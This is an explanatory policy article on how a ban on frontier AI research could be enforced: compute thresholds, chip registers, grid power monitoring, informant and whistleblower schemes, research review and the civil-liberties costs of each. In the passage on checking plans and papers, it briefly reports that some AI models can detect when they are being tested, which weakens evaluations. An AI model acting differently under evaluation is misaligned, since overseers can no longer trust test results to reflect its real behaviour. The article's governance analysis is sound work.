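# Enforcing a Ban on AI Research: Monitoring, Mandatory Reporting, Informants and Civil Liberties

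## What a ban would prohibit and what enforcing it involves

A ban on AI research would outlaw work that makes artificial intelligence systems more capable. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Many begin with a pause, a temporary or indefinite halt to training more capable systems while existing ones stay in use. Advocates hold that governments can police a pause much as they police other dangerous technology, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in its *Summary* of a draft treaty, uses nuclear non-proliferation as the model. Critics such as Neuralink co-founder Max Hodak reply that enforcement would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hodak was answering Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety on a panel covered in *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026).

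How much surveillance a ban would need depends on what it forbids, and proposals differ on that.

### Training bans and research bans

Progress in frontier AI depends on three inputs. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Data is the text, images and artificially generated material that models learn from. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. For instance, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores higher on PhD-level science questions.

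A training ban limits compute by prohibiting anyone from training a model with more than a stated number of operations. A run large enough to matter at the frontier needs thousands of specialised chips, which take up space and draw a lot of power. A research ban mainly targets algorithms, prohibiting work at any scale that would make AI more capable or more efficient. Such work may involve only a few people, some code and an idea.

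*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of MIRI's draft, proposes a research ban even though it acknowledges that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". The draft includes the ban because a training ban alone would become less effective as algorithms improve. By its figure, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10,000 of Nvidia's H100s today, the data-centre chips that serve as the usual unit of AI hardware. After five years at that rate, the same result in the same time would take about 40 chips. At the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s lower rate of twofold, it would take about 310, and at its upper rate of sixfold, one or two. Authorities would eventually have to start monitoring ordinary computers,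 which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would in any case be wrong.

Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut compute needs about sevenfold by itself. An approach outside current methods might need far less still.

The case for a research ban depends heavily on how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and nobody knows that rate well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a median reduction of about tenfold a year, from individual estimates that run from 2 to 400, and describes its method as "quite unreliable". *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), points to smaller gains. They removed recent innovations from a small model and measured how much more compute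 it then needed to reach the same performance. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and the total stayed under a hundredfold even with an allowance for those they could not test, compared with the standard estimate of 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023. They argue that most of the difference comes from methods that help only at large scale. The transformer's advantage over the older design it replaced was about 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one.

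If they are right, someone with a small hidden cluster gains much less from each year's research than the headline rate implies, and a training ban would stay effective longer than calculated above. But their experiments used very small models, and they extrapolated the result to large ones.

The amount of hardware that research requires also matters, because a chip limit that prevented research would make a separate research ban unnecessary. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated from the original papers how much compute it took to develop each of 36 innovations used by the developers of two leading open models. About half would have been possible on eight H100s or fewer. The inventors of the transformer trained their models on a single machine with eight chips of an older type. At 2025 prices, eight H100s cost roughly $250,000,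 more than a hobbyist could afford but well within a university department's budget. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable".

Barnett's count covers only published successes, so it leaves out failed experiments and most of the later work of confirming that an idea holds up in a large model. The amount of hardware used to develop innovations has also roughly doubled each year, and if that trend continued, the median innovation of 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s. Chip limits would then slow research somewhat, but they would still leave much of it undetected, and the authorities would have to monitor people to find it.

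### From definition to punishment

To enforce either ban, the authorities define the offence, detect a possible violation, investigate it, prove it and punish it. The bans differ at nearly every step.

A ban on AI training can be defined by a number, such as a compute threshold. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the tools for a halt by technical readiness and finds no technical obstacle to setting such a threshold. It gives a lower rating to defining and prohibiting dangerous lines of algorithmic research, which still needs significant effort.

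Developers build right up to a numerical limit. In the 2023 debate summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, predicted that legal laboratories would exploit technicalities, for example by training models with fewer parameters than the limit and using them more efficiently. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that don't require counting the operations in any one run. The simplest version would require a company to spend all its compute on inference, that is, on running finished models for customers. A looser version would require perhaps 70% for customers and 25% for safety work, with the code and outputs of the safety work published so that outsiders can see what it was. A third would let companies use only older models, perhaps nine months past the end of training, to automate their own AI research.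 Auditors inside the companies would check compliance, so these rules suit only companies the authorities already know about.

A research ban has to describe what it prohibits in words, whereas a training ban can use a numerical threshold. The MIRI draft, for example, covers improvements to training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities" toward superintelligence, but exempts research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. It leaves a technical body to decide where the boundary lies.

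Detection of large-scale training can start from chips and electricity. Research is much harder to detect. Scher observes that data centres and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and that it needs relatively few chips. The difference between training and research is smallest at the investigation stage. Researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and results, so a search of premises, files and computers has a fair chance of finding written evidence if somebody has given investigators a reason to search.

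Illegal research is harder to prove than illegal training. A prosecutor can prove illegal training by showing which chips ran, for how long and on what, and comparing the total with the limit. For illegal research, the prosecutor has to show that the work would have advanced frontier AI, which the researcher may not have known at the time of the experiment. Scher cites industry practitioners who report that many ideas do well in small tests and then fail in large models. A defendant could say, perhaps truthfully, that the new method was meant for a medical model and that its wider use came as a surprise.

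Punishment is the least developed step in the proposals. Scher and colleagues ask each state to set penalties proportionate to the violation and severe enough to deter, and Scher thinks prison sentences are plausible.

### Three kinds of violator

Scher's analysis of verification (methods that give one party justified confidence that another is obeying the rules) covers three kinds of violator. The distinction matters because a measure that stops one kind may do nothing about another.

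The first is a secret state project, something like a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. It has good security and may have its own data centres, and other governments may not know it exists. Domestic law is little help, since the state that should prosecute is the offender. Foreign intelligence services have to find the project or a defector has to reveal it, and any punishment comes from other states.

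A known company is a very different target. Scher gives the examples of OpenAI and DeepSeek, which are highly skilled at AI development, generally law-abiding, and already familiar to the authorities. A company that has to submit to monitoring is a declared organisation, so inspectors know where to go. Their difficulty is telling permitted work from prohibited work once they are inside, since the same staff and machines can do both.

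There are also small independent groups of rogue academics or other researchers with modest resources, some of whom may be acting from ideological conviction. Scher expects them to make progress slowly or through a wholly new approach, if they make any. They are also the hardest to detect, because they need no permission to begin and half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue would have fitted on hardware they could buy.

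A covert project currently needs skilled people as well as chips, and people leave traces and sometimes talk. Scher points out that once AI systems can do most of the research, compute alone may be enough, which would help both secret state projects and small groups evade a ban. Inside a known company, automation could instead make enforcement easier, because intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring employees.

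### The deterrence condition

No authority will find every violation, so a ban also has to discourage people from trying. The basic condition is

p × F > G

where p is the probability that the authorities catch and punish the violator, F is the penalty and G is the gain from the violation. A violator who simply weighs costs against benefits will obey when the left side is larger.

The probability p is the product of the probabilities of the steps above. Suppose a company expects to make $50 million from a prohibited training run, and would keep the money even if convicted. The authorities notice 40% of such runs, gather enough evidence in half the cases they notice, and win half the cases they bring. Then p is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%, and the fine has to exceed $500 million. If the company is worth only $300 million, no fine can deter it. If the authorities notice 80% of runs, p rises to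 20% and a fine of a little over $250 million is enough, which the company can pay.

Studies of ordinary crime generally find that doubling the penalty deters less than doubling the chance of capture, although the formula treats the two as equal. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, reviewing that research in *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters crime, rather than the severity of the punishment. The US National Institute of Justice, drawing on his work in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". A research ban would have trouble making capture certain, and long prison sentences, though easy to legislate, would probably make up for little of that shortfall.

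*Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) treats rule-breaking as a response to how likely people think they are to be caught, so visible enforcement has value beyond the cases it catches. Tyler also reports that researchers see deterrence as a costly way to gain a little compliance, and that other approaches work as well or better at lower cost.

That last finding helps the advocates. Many researchers and nearly all investors would presumably leave a field once it became illegal, whatever their odds of getting caught. Scher's informal guess, which he calls speculative, is that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If 10,000 people do such work now, that would leave the equivalent of 100 to 1,000. The people who carry on after a ban are likely to be those with the strongest motives or a government behind them, so studies of ordinary offenders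 may be a poor guide to their behavior.

### Who reports, and why

Where enforcers can learn little from chips, they have to rely on people who know about the banned research. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis give whistleblower channels and espionage their highest grade for technical readiness, and give the monitoring of consumer computers their lowest, which means that no working prototype exists.

An informant is anyone who reports another person's suspected violation to the authorities, whether out of conviction, out of duty, under pressure or for pay. A whistleblower chooses to report wrongdoing in their own organisation. A mandated reporter is legally required to report. A paid informant reports for a reward, and an undercover agent works for the authorities from the start.

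| | Who chooses | Who pays | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower | The insider | Nobody | None |
| Mandated reporter | The law | Nobody | A legal penalty for the person who stayed silent |
| Paid informant | The informant | The state, sometimes out of the offender's fine | None, apart from the lost reward |
| Undercover agent | The agency | The agency, as a salary | Discipline by the agency |

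A declared company might be allowed to run its existing models but not train new ones. An engineer there might notice that a colleague's overnight jobs, which he books as inference, move far more data between chips than inference should. Scher and colleagues note that training produces this kind of traffic, but a badly written program might too.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a colleague is conducting a banned training run. If the law only protects whistleblowers, she may talk to him first, wait until she is sure, or let it go, with no legal penalty for staying silent. A duty to report takes most of that choice away. If he turns out to be guilty and she kept quiet, she has committed an offence too, so she has reason to report a suspicion that she only half believes. If the law instead offers a reward, the choice is hers again, but she has a motive to collect evidence before she reports.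 If the reward grows with the fine, she also has a motive to let the run grow. An undercover operation may not involve her at all. An officer posing as a recruiter for a secret project offers the colleague a place on it and waits to see whether he accepts.

Actual schemes mix these types. Scher's model for whistleblowing on secret AI projects is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for people who report financial wrongdoing. It gives them 10–30% of the sanctions the commission collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. They choose to come forward, as whistleblowers do, and the state pays them. In 1973 James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, ordered every employee to report activities outside the agency's charter, which imposed a duty on insiders who could previously have decided for themselves whether to report.

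## Tracking chips and data centres

Enforcers need informants less when an offence leaves physical traces, and a large training run leaves many. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations needs 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) puts the draw of one H100 and its share of the server at about a kilowatt, and cooling adds at least 30%. The site therefore needs about 40 megawatts, as much as 33,000 American homes.

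Eight H100s, which fit in a single server, can finish a run of 10²¹ operations in under four days, using about as much electricity as ten homes. About half of the innovations in Barnett's 2025 catalogue came from experiments of that size or smaller.

Authorities who monitor hardware have a good chance of stopping a large training run and almost no chance of stopping a small one. Their ability to stop mid-sized runs depends on where the law sets its limits and how long those limits stay meaningful as training methods improve.

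### Turning a threshold into a count of chips

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would ban new training above 10²⁴ operations and further training of an older model above 10²³. For training between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total operations, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. Training below 10²² would need no permission.

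These limits are far below the compute used to train frontier models. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and DeepSeek-V3, a leading open Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low partly to leave a margin in case algorithms improve.

Inspectors can't count the operations in an undeclared run, so the draft also limits how fast anyone can compute outside declared facilities. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Chips belong to one group if they share a site or a fast network, and a separate cap on memory makes it harder to combine many small groups. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s using fast, low-precision arithmetic would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. At that rate, the 10²⁶ run would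 take 200 years.

### From the factory to the register

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce those processors, and three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying an AI agreement and concluded that authorities could keep track of new chips even under a very low threshold. If tracking failed, they could halt production at a handful of plants. The MIRI draft requires a halt at any plant where tracking doesn't work, although Scher and colleagues caution that China is building its own supply chain.

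Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owner, but it had matched only 15% of the total to a particular facility. Chinese owners held another 1.12 million, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. The 10²⁶ run would need less than 1% of that last group. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government with access to sales records and the power to demand answers should do much better. It would also have to deal with smuggling, which Scher and colleagues think has probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

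Old chips remain a danger even as new sales make them a shrinking share of the total. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). But as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger comes from the absolute number of untracked chips, and 29,000 of them can do the same run however many others are monitored.

The draft gives governments 120 days to find every group of chips above the limit and move it into a declared facility. They then keep a register of each group's location, chip types, serial numbers and network links, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving anything. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

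The draft's appendix gives a slower timeline. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, but to take two years to find the smallest. Satellites and power data help find the largest sites but are useless for clusters of 16 chips. For clusters that small, Scher and colleagues rely on compulsory declarations, payments to owners who give up their chips, sting operations and surveillance of the black market, so hardware enforcement already depends heavily on people at this scale.

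### Looking for undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for detecting sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because large cooling equipment is hard to disguise. The site in the example would be four times that size.

Electricity data may reveal much smaller clusters. Parshall calculated that a cluster at the draft's 16-chip limit would draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, day and night, as much as 20 American households. That makes a private house a very unlikely place for one. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average, but most businesses use much less at night. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged above 50 kilowatts, only six had a nearly constant load. The sample wasn't representative, but a national model of building energy use gave an even lower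 share. Newer chips need less power for the same work, which reduces the cluster's draw to between 15 and 18 kilowatts, still as much as at least a dozen homes.

Utilities have looked for hidden electricity use before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at some 4,000 sites, each of which drew about as much power as a 16-chip cluster, by Parshall's estimate. The provincial utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power that customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%. This shows that utilities can find loads of that size, but it is weaker evidence that they could find an operator who pays the bill, because paid-for electricity doesn't create the same mismatch.

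A cluster is harder to detect on the premises of a large legitimate electricity consumer, where its load doesn't stand out. Parshall proposes inspecting a sample of possible hosts. In many scenarios, the number of inspections needed is of the same order as the roughly 30,000 that the US workplace safety agency carries out each year. Only about fifty American industrial sites draw enough power to mask 20,000 chips, and all belong to well-documented industries such as steel and oil refining. These results apply only to the public grid, since Parshall leaves sites with their own generators for later work.

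### Checking what declared chips do

Once inspectors are inside a declared data centre, they have to tell permitted inference from prohibited training. Parshall reports that patterns of power use over time can distinguish the two, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that such signals would be enough against a state trying to disguise its work. They prefer to restrict the connections between chips. Groups of perhaps 128 chips would have fast internal links, but their external links would be only fast enough to carry text to and from users, which is too slow for the constant exchange of updates in a large training run. Inspectors could enforce this with modest changes to existing equipment and without reading any code.

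Another method is compute accounting. The operator logs what every chip does, and inspectors rerun a sample of the logged jobs on computers that both sides trust and check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. This works best when the threshold is high compared with the size of the site. The 29,000 chips in the example can perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take only 1% of their time, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of it. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate, and at the same rate per chip it could in principle perform 10²⁴ operations in about half an hour. Periodic audits would be a weak safeguard at such a site. The MIRI draft therefore begins with inspectors who have continuous physical access, and it requires operators to switch off any chips whose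 use they can't verify.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the policy research organisation RAND, proposes a narrower system. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and it aims to keep models, data and code secret from the inspectors. Three of its six layers of checks are technical: security features built into the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that record signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Once fully built, each layer is meant to provide evidence of compliance on its own, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

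This design would leave universities and small companies alone, which makes it much easier to accept than the MIRI draft, but it couldn't enforce the draft's thresholds. A thousand H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month, and the design doesn't cover a project that small and short. It is suited to a halt at the present frontier, around 10²⁶ operations and above. Governments would need something stricter if smaller projects could reach the same capability.

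Neither system is ready. Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but that violators could probably get around the technical layers until engineers have done much more work. Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort, even if training across many sites turns out to work well.

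Some of that effort has begun. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two early projects. Amodo is building a system that reruns declared work from a rack of Nvidia chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including the failures. Because Amodo has a commercial interest in this technology, the test results will be better evidence than its own optimistic account.

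### How long a threshold lasts

The threshold of 10²⁴ operations is a proxy for capability, but the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. If it falls threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, a developer could match the capability of today's 10²⁶-operation run next year with 9,600 chips instead of 29,000. Those chips would draw about 13 megawatts, close to the limit of reliable satellite detection. A year later, the developer would need only 3,200 chips drawing about 4 megawatts, and enforcers would have to use other methods to find them.

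More recent estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests 60-fold for reaching a level that an earlier model has reached, as a covert project would be doing if it tried to copy the frontier. The table shows how many H100s would match today's 10²⁶ run in 100 days.

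| Years from now | Twofold fall a year | Threefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 14,500 | 9,600 | 2,900 |
| 2 | 7,200 | 3,200 | 290 |
| 3 | 3,600 | 1,100 | 29 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 360 | 3 |
| 5 | 900 | 120 | 1 |

At the threefold rate, the run fits within the draft's 16-chip limit after almost seven years. It takes a little over three years at the tenfold rate and nearly eleven at the twofold rate.

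All these rates come from small, messy datasets. Epoch AI notes that developers rarely publish how much compute they used, that benchmarks go out of date quickly, and that the estimates mostly miss gains from the later stages of training. One critic argued that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than an earlier estimate by the same author. The rates also reflect the work of thousands of people openly developing better methods, so a research ban that worked would slow the decline.

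A research ban might still miss one source of progress. Epoch AI suspects that much of the improvement comes from better training data, including text that stronger models generate to train weaker ones. In one early case, developers trained a small model to imitate a larger one, and it kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute. A pause would leave the strong models in service, so developers could keep using them to train weaker ones after algorithmic research had stopped.

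Governments can respond by lowering the thresholds, but they would then have to monitor more and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for hidden chips to fail well before tracking new chips or controlling declared ones does, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check.

### Small experiments and large ones

"Attention Is All You Need" used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations for all its models, by Barnett's 2025 estimate, and eight H100s could repeat that work in three and a half hours. A quarter of the 36 innovations in the catalogue needed almost no training, since many were faster ways to compute the same result. Barnett counted the compute that researchers actually used, but they would have used less under a cap, so a limit of eight H100s might have stopped fewer than half of the innovations.

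However, Scher reports that promising methods often fail in large models, so researchers also have to run large tests, which are easier to detect. The best evidence for this comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of data. The benefit of both changes grows with the size of the run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that a method might double efficiency in a tiny run and improve it a thousandfold in a huge one, so a researcher who saw only the tiny run could not know about the larger gain.

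If that pattern holds, a group with eight chips could invent the next transformer and be unable to tell it from a dozen minor improvements. Epoch AI calculates that the results imply a yearly improvement of only 2.2-fold for runs of 10²³ operations, but it calls the extrapolation from runs of at most 10¹⁸ heroic. In the year before Epoch AI wrote, capabilities also rose although training compute grew little, and better data explains that rise more easily than scale does.

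The reply is probably right about most ideas, but ideas are easy to store and pass on. Small groups could collect promising methods during a ban, and a state with a secret cluster, or a company after the ban ended, could then test them all in a few months. Chip limits delay the use of such discoveries more than they prevent it.

### Secret and scattered sites

A government that breaks its own agreement can exempt a site from domestic inspection and keep its purchases out of public records. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments expecting a ban might also stockpile chips before it starts, and that some may have chips at military sites that they won't open to a rival. Even a state that was hiding nothing would then struggle to prove it. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips, which pass through a few known factories before reaching any data centre, because they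 consider secret data centres hard to find.

If inspectors track all new AI chips, a secret stockpile can't grow, and its chips will typically be useful for only a few years. But better algorithms let an ageing cluster do more. A ban that controls chips but not research could therefore leave a hidden cluster more dangerous each year, even as its hardware wears out.

A violator might also divide one training run among many small sites. Developers already have methods for this, but they make training less efficient. These methods are another reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of buildings. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by lowering the size limit, capping the memory of unregistered clusters, or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic, though a skilled operator might evade the traffic checks.

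Dividing a run among many sites also creates a weakness, because inspectors need to find only one site to expose the whole project. Suppose a violator splits 29,000 chips into groups of 16, which makes about 1,800 sites, and inspectors have a 1 in 500 chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, inspectors will find at least one site with a probability of 97%. If the number of chips needed then falls by a factor of three each year, after three years the same project needs only 67 sites. The probability of finding at least one falls to about 13%, even though inspectors are just as likely to find each site as before.

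A secret project may need to succeed only once. Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and that anyone with access can copy it. Once such a model existed, chip controls would have to cover even small clusters that only run models. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models probably couldn't advance AI research much just by running, but Scher now expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of that research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

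### What chip records reveal about people

Much of this monitoring reveals little about anyone's private life. A register of serial numbers and locations describes company property. A data centre's total power use, the volume of traffic between its chips and the number of chips switched on may reveal business secrets, but they don't show what any customer wrote or read.

Electricity data is more sensitive when it comes from homes. Sacramento's municipal utility searched its records for customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts and sent lists of them to the police. A ban with a 16-chip limit wouldn't need such searches, since a 16-chip cluster uses about seven times as much power. Parshall finds that sensors on neighbourhood power lines can often detect a cluster of that size switching on at night, without reading household meters. A much lower limit would lose that advantage. One H100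 with its cooling draws about 1.6 kilowatts, little more than an average home, so utilities looking for single chips would again have to study how individual households use electricity.

The authorities have to inspect content when they need to know what a computation was for. They can cap the speed of a cable without reading anything, but to rerun a declared job they need its code and data. Under the MIRI draft, these inspections begin at 10²² operations, about a week's work for 16 chips. Inspectors check the code against the list of approved techniques and get supervised access to all the training data. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this data may include health and banking records, and propose access logs and a ban on removing data from the site.

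The technical designs try to avoid such access. Harack and colleagues propose running the checks in a data centre that both sides have verified, which would keep the underlying material private. Amodo describes systems that test one agreed claim, such as that a set of chips is doing only inference, without the operator revealing its models or data. If these designs work, inspectors could enforce a training ban at large sites while learning very little about the people who use them.

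Tracking chips and data centres would help less if the authorities had to control how people use finished models. Proof that a chip is running an approved model doesn't show whether the user is planning a holiday or designing a better training method. To find that out, someone has to screen prompts and code, or cloud providers have to report on their customers. Either approach makes constitutional limits on searches much harder to avoid.

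## Monitoring researchers and their work

A research ban also covers the small-scale work that chip controls miss. To enforce it, authorities have to check what people study, write and program. Articles VIII and IX of the MIRI draft define the prohibition and describe how states would police it, and Scher's 2026 catalogue lists a wider range of methods.

### What counts as restricted research

In Article VIII, Scher and colleagues restrict research that would "materially advance" the world toward artificial superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. The list includes better training methods, ways to train a model across scattered sites, better AI chips and better ways of making them. Research on training over ordinary internet connections would fall under the ban even if the researcher had no interest in superintelligence, because it would help others evade chip controls. The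 restrictions could later extend beyond machine learning, for example to brain-inspired AI, if another approach seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

Controlled research could continue under monitoring, while prohibited research would have to stop. A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would decide which work is controlled and which is prohibited. It would also answer researchers' questions about borderline cases and could change the boundary between the two categories. States would have to avoid funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Because this clause covers teaching, a national law based on it could apply to a lecturer who had never run an experiment.

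The boundary between lawful and prohibited research could move quickly. The version of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets the head of the new agency change the boundary immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless a 15-member Executive Council approves it. Speed matters because a dangerous method can spread online within days, but a doctoral student could start a lawful project and find it prohibited a week later.

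Scher and colleagues compare the division to the American agency that decides which nuclear information is secret. They acknowledge that companies and universities around the world already have much of the relevant AI knowledge, a difficulty that the comparison hides. Thousands of engineers adjust training methods every day, but few people ever come across a warhead design at work.

### Whom the authorities would watch

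Article IX requires each state to have a domestic agency to enforce the research ban. The agency would stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules to them and impose penalties. It would also run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. For example, a team that found a powerful general training method while working on a medical model could hand over the result without publishing it. Scher and colleagues leave the penalties to national law, though they suggest in a footnote that states might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

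Scher and colleagues also see a role for incentives. A ban would put many specialists out of work, and some might accept an offer from a secret project. They cite the International Science and Technology Center as a model. Governments set it up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

Other countries would want their own evidence that the domestic agency was doing its job. The draft lets American and Chinese officials interview people who used to work on restricted topics or now work close to them, and the researcher's home state may supervise the interview. The two countries would also place auditors in selected organisations, and inspectors would monitor researchers' employment status. In the version of *Article IX* on the book's website, inspectors would also monitor researchers' "whereabouts".

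Monitoring where researchers are is more intrusive than monitoring where they work. An annual declaration or a tax record can show where someone works, and it might reveal that a dozen specialists had left their jobs in the same month with no new employer. To find out where those specialists are, the authorities would need travel records, phone data or regular check-ins. Courts normally impose check-ins on people awaiting trial or on parole, but these researchers would be under no suspicion.

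The burden also depends on how many people are on the list. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 named contributors to six leading models and, allowing for companies that publish no names, estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Far fewer may be indispensable. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to build a frontier model with a huge budget. The table shows how many full-time inspectors would be needed to interview everyone once a year if each interview takes two inspector-days and an inspector works 220 days a year.

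| Group | People | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers critical to frontier development | Hundreds (500 used here) | 5 |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | 5,000 | 45 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | 640 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | 9,100 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions (10 million used here) | 91,000 |

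Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter, and a government could easily interview that many. A list of these researchers would work best at the start, when it contained nearly everyone with the necessary skills. Students would keep learning the subject, and a small group with a wholly new approach might include nobody on the list.

Most people on it would also have stopped doing the banned work. Scher speculates that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If so, the monitoring would mainly affect people who were obeying the ban. He adds that the size of the fall depends on whether people believe the state will enforce the law.

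### Checking plans and papers

Scher's catalogue presents 28 mechanisms as candidates for further study. Some aren't ready, and he thinks some may prove undesirable. He is also unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban. He groups the mechanisms by target, such as covert projects or declared organisations, but ordering them by how much they intrude on a person is more useful for assessing their effects on civil liberties.

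The least intrusive monitoring methods examine products. If compute and research are both frozen, AI models should stop improving, so inspectors could test new models for unexplained gains. This might expose a known company quietly using a prohibited method, but not a project that keeps its model secret. Test results are also less reliable now that some models can detect when they are being tested.

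Pre-registration requires researchers in sensitive fields to submit their plans before they begin, as doctors do before a clinical trial. It mainly helps established organisations avoid breaking the law by accident, but it also helps prosecutors. If prohibited work is discovered, either the authorities approved the plan, in which case the mistake is theirs, or the researcher never submitted it. Failing to submit a plan is an offence in itself, and a prosecutor can prove it without showing how the method would have affected frontier AI.

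The weakness is that reviewers have to predict where research will lead. They might approve a plan to improve medical image analysis that ends up producing a better way to train every kind of model, or reject dozens of harmless plans to avoid one such mistake. People running a covert project wouldn't register it.

Reviewing papers before publication avoids some of that guesswork, because the result already exists. The authorities could stop academics from spreading a dangerous method, including those who found it by accident or wanted to publish it on principle. But the academics would still know the method, and a company that never intended to publish could still use such a method privately. Computer scientists also often share code during a project, so review would come too late unless it covered code as well as papers. American law already restricts some nuclear publications and patent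 applications, although the constitutional basis for such rules is contested.

### Watching people at work

Monitoring software goes further by recording what people do during the day. Companies already use programs that log activity on work computers and block attempts to copy confidential files. Scher proposes that high-risk organisations and researchers install similar software under the supervision of outside inspectors. The software could catch an employee of a known company who ran forbidden experiments at work, or a manager who told a team to do so.

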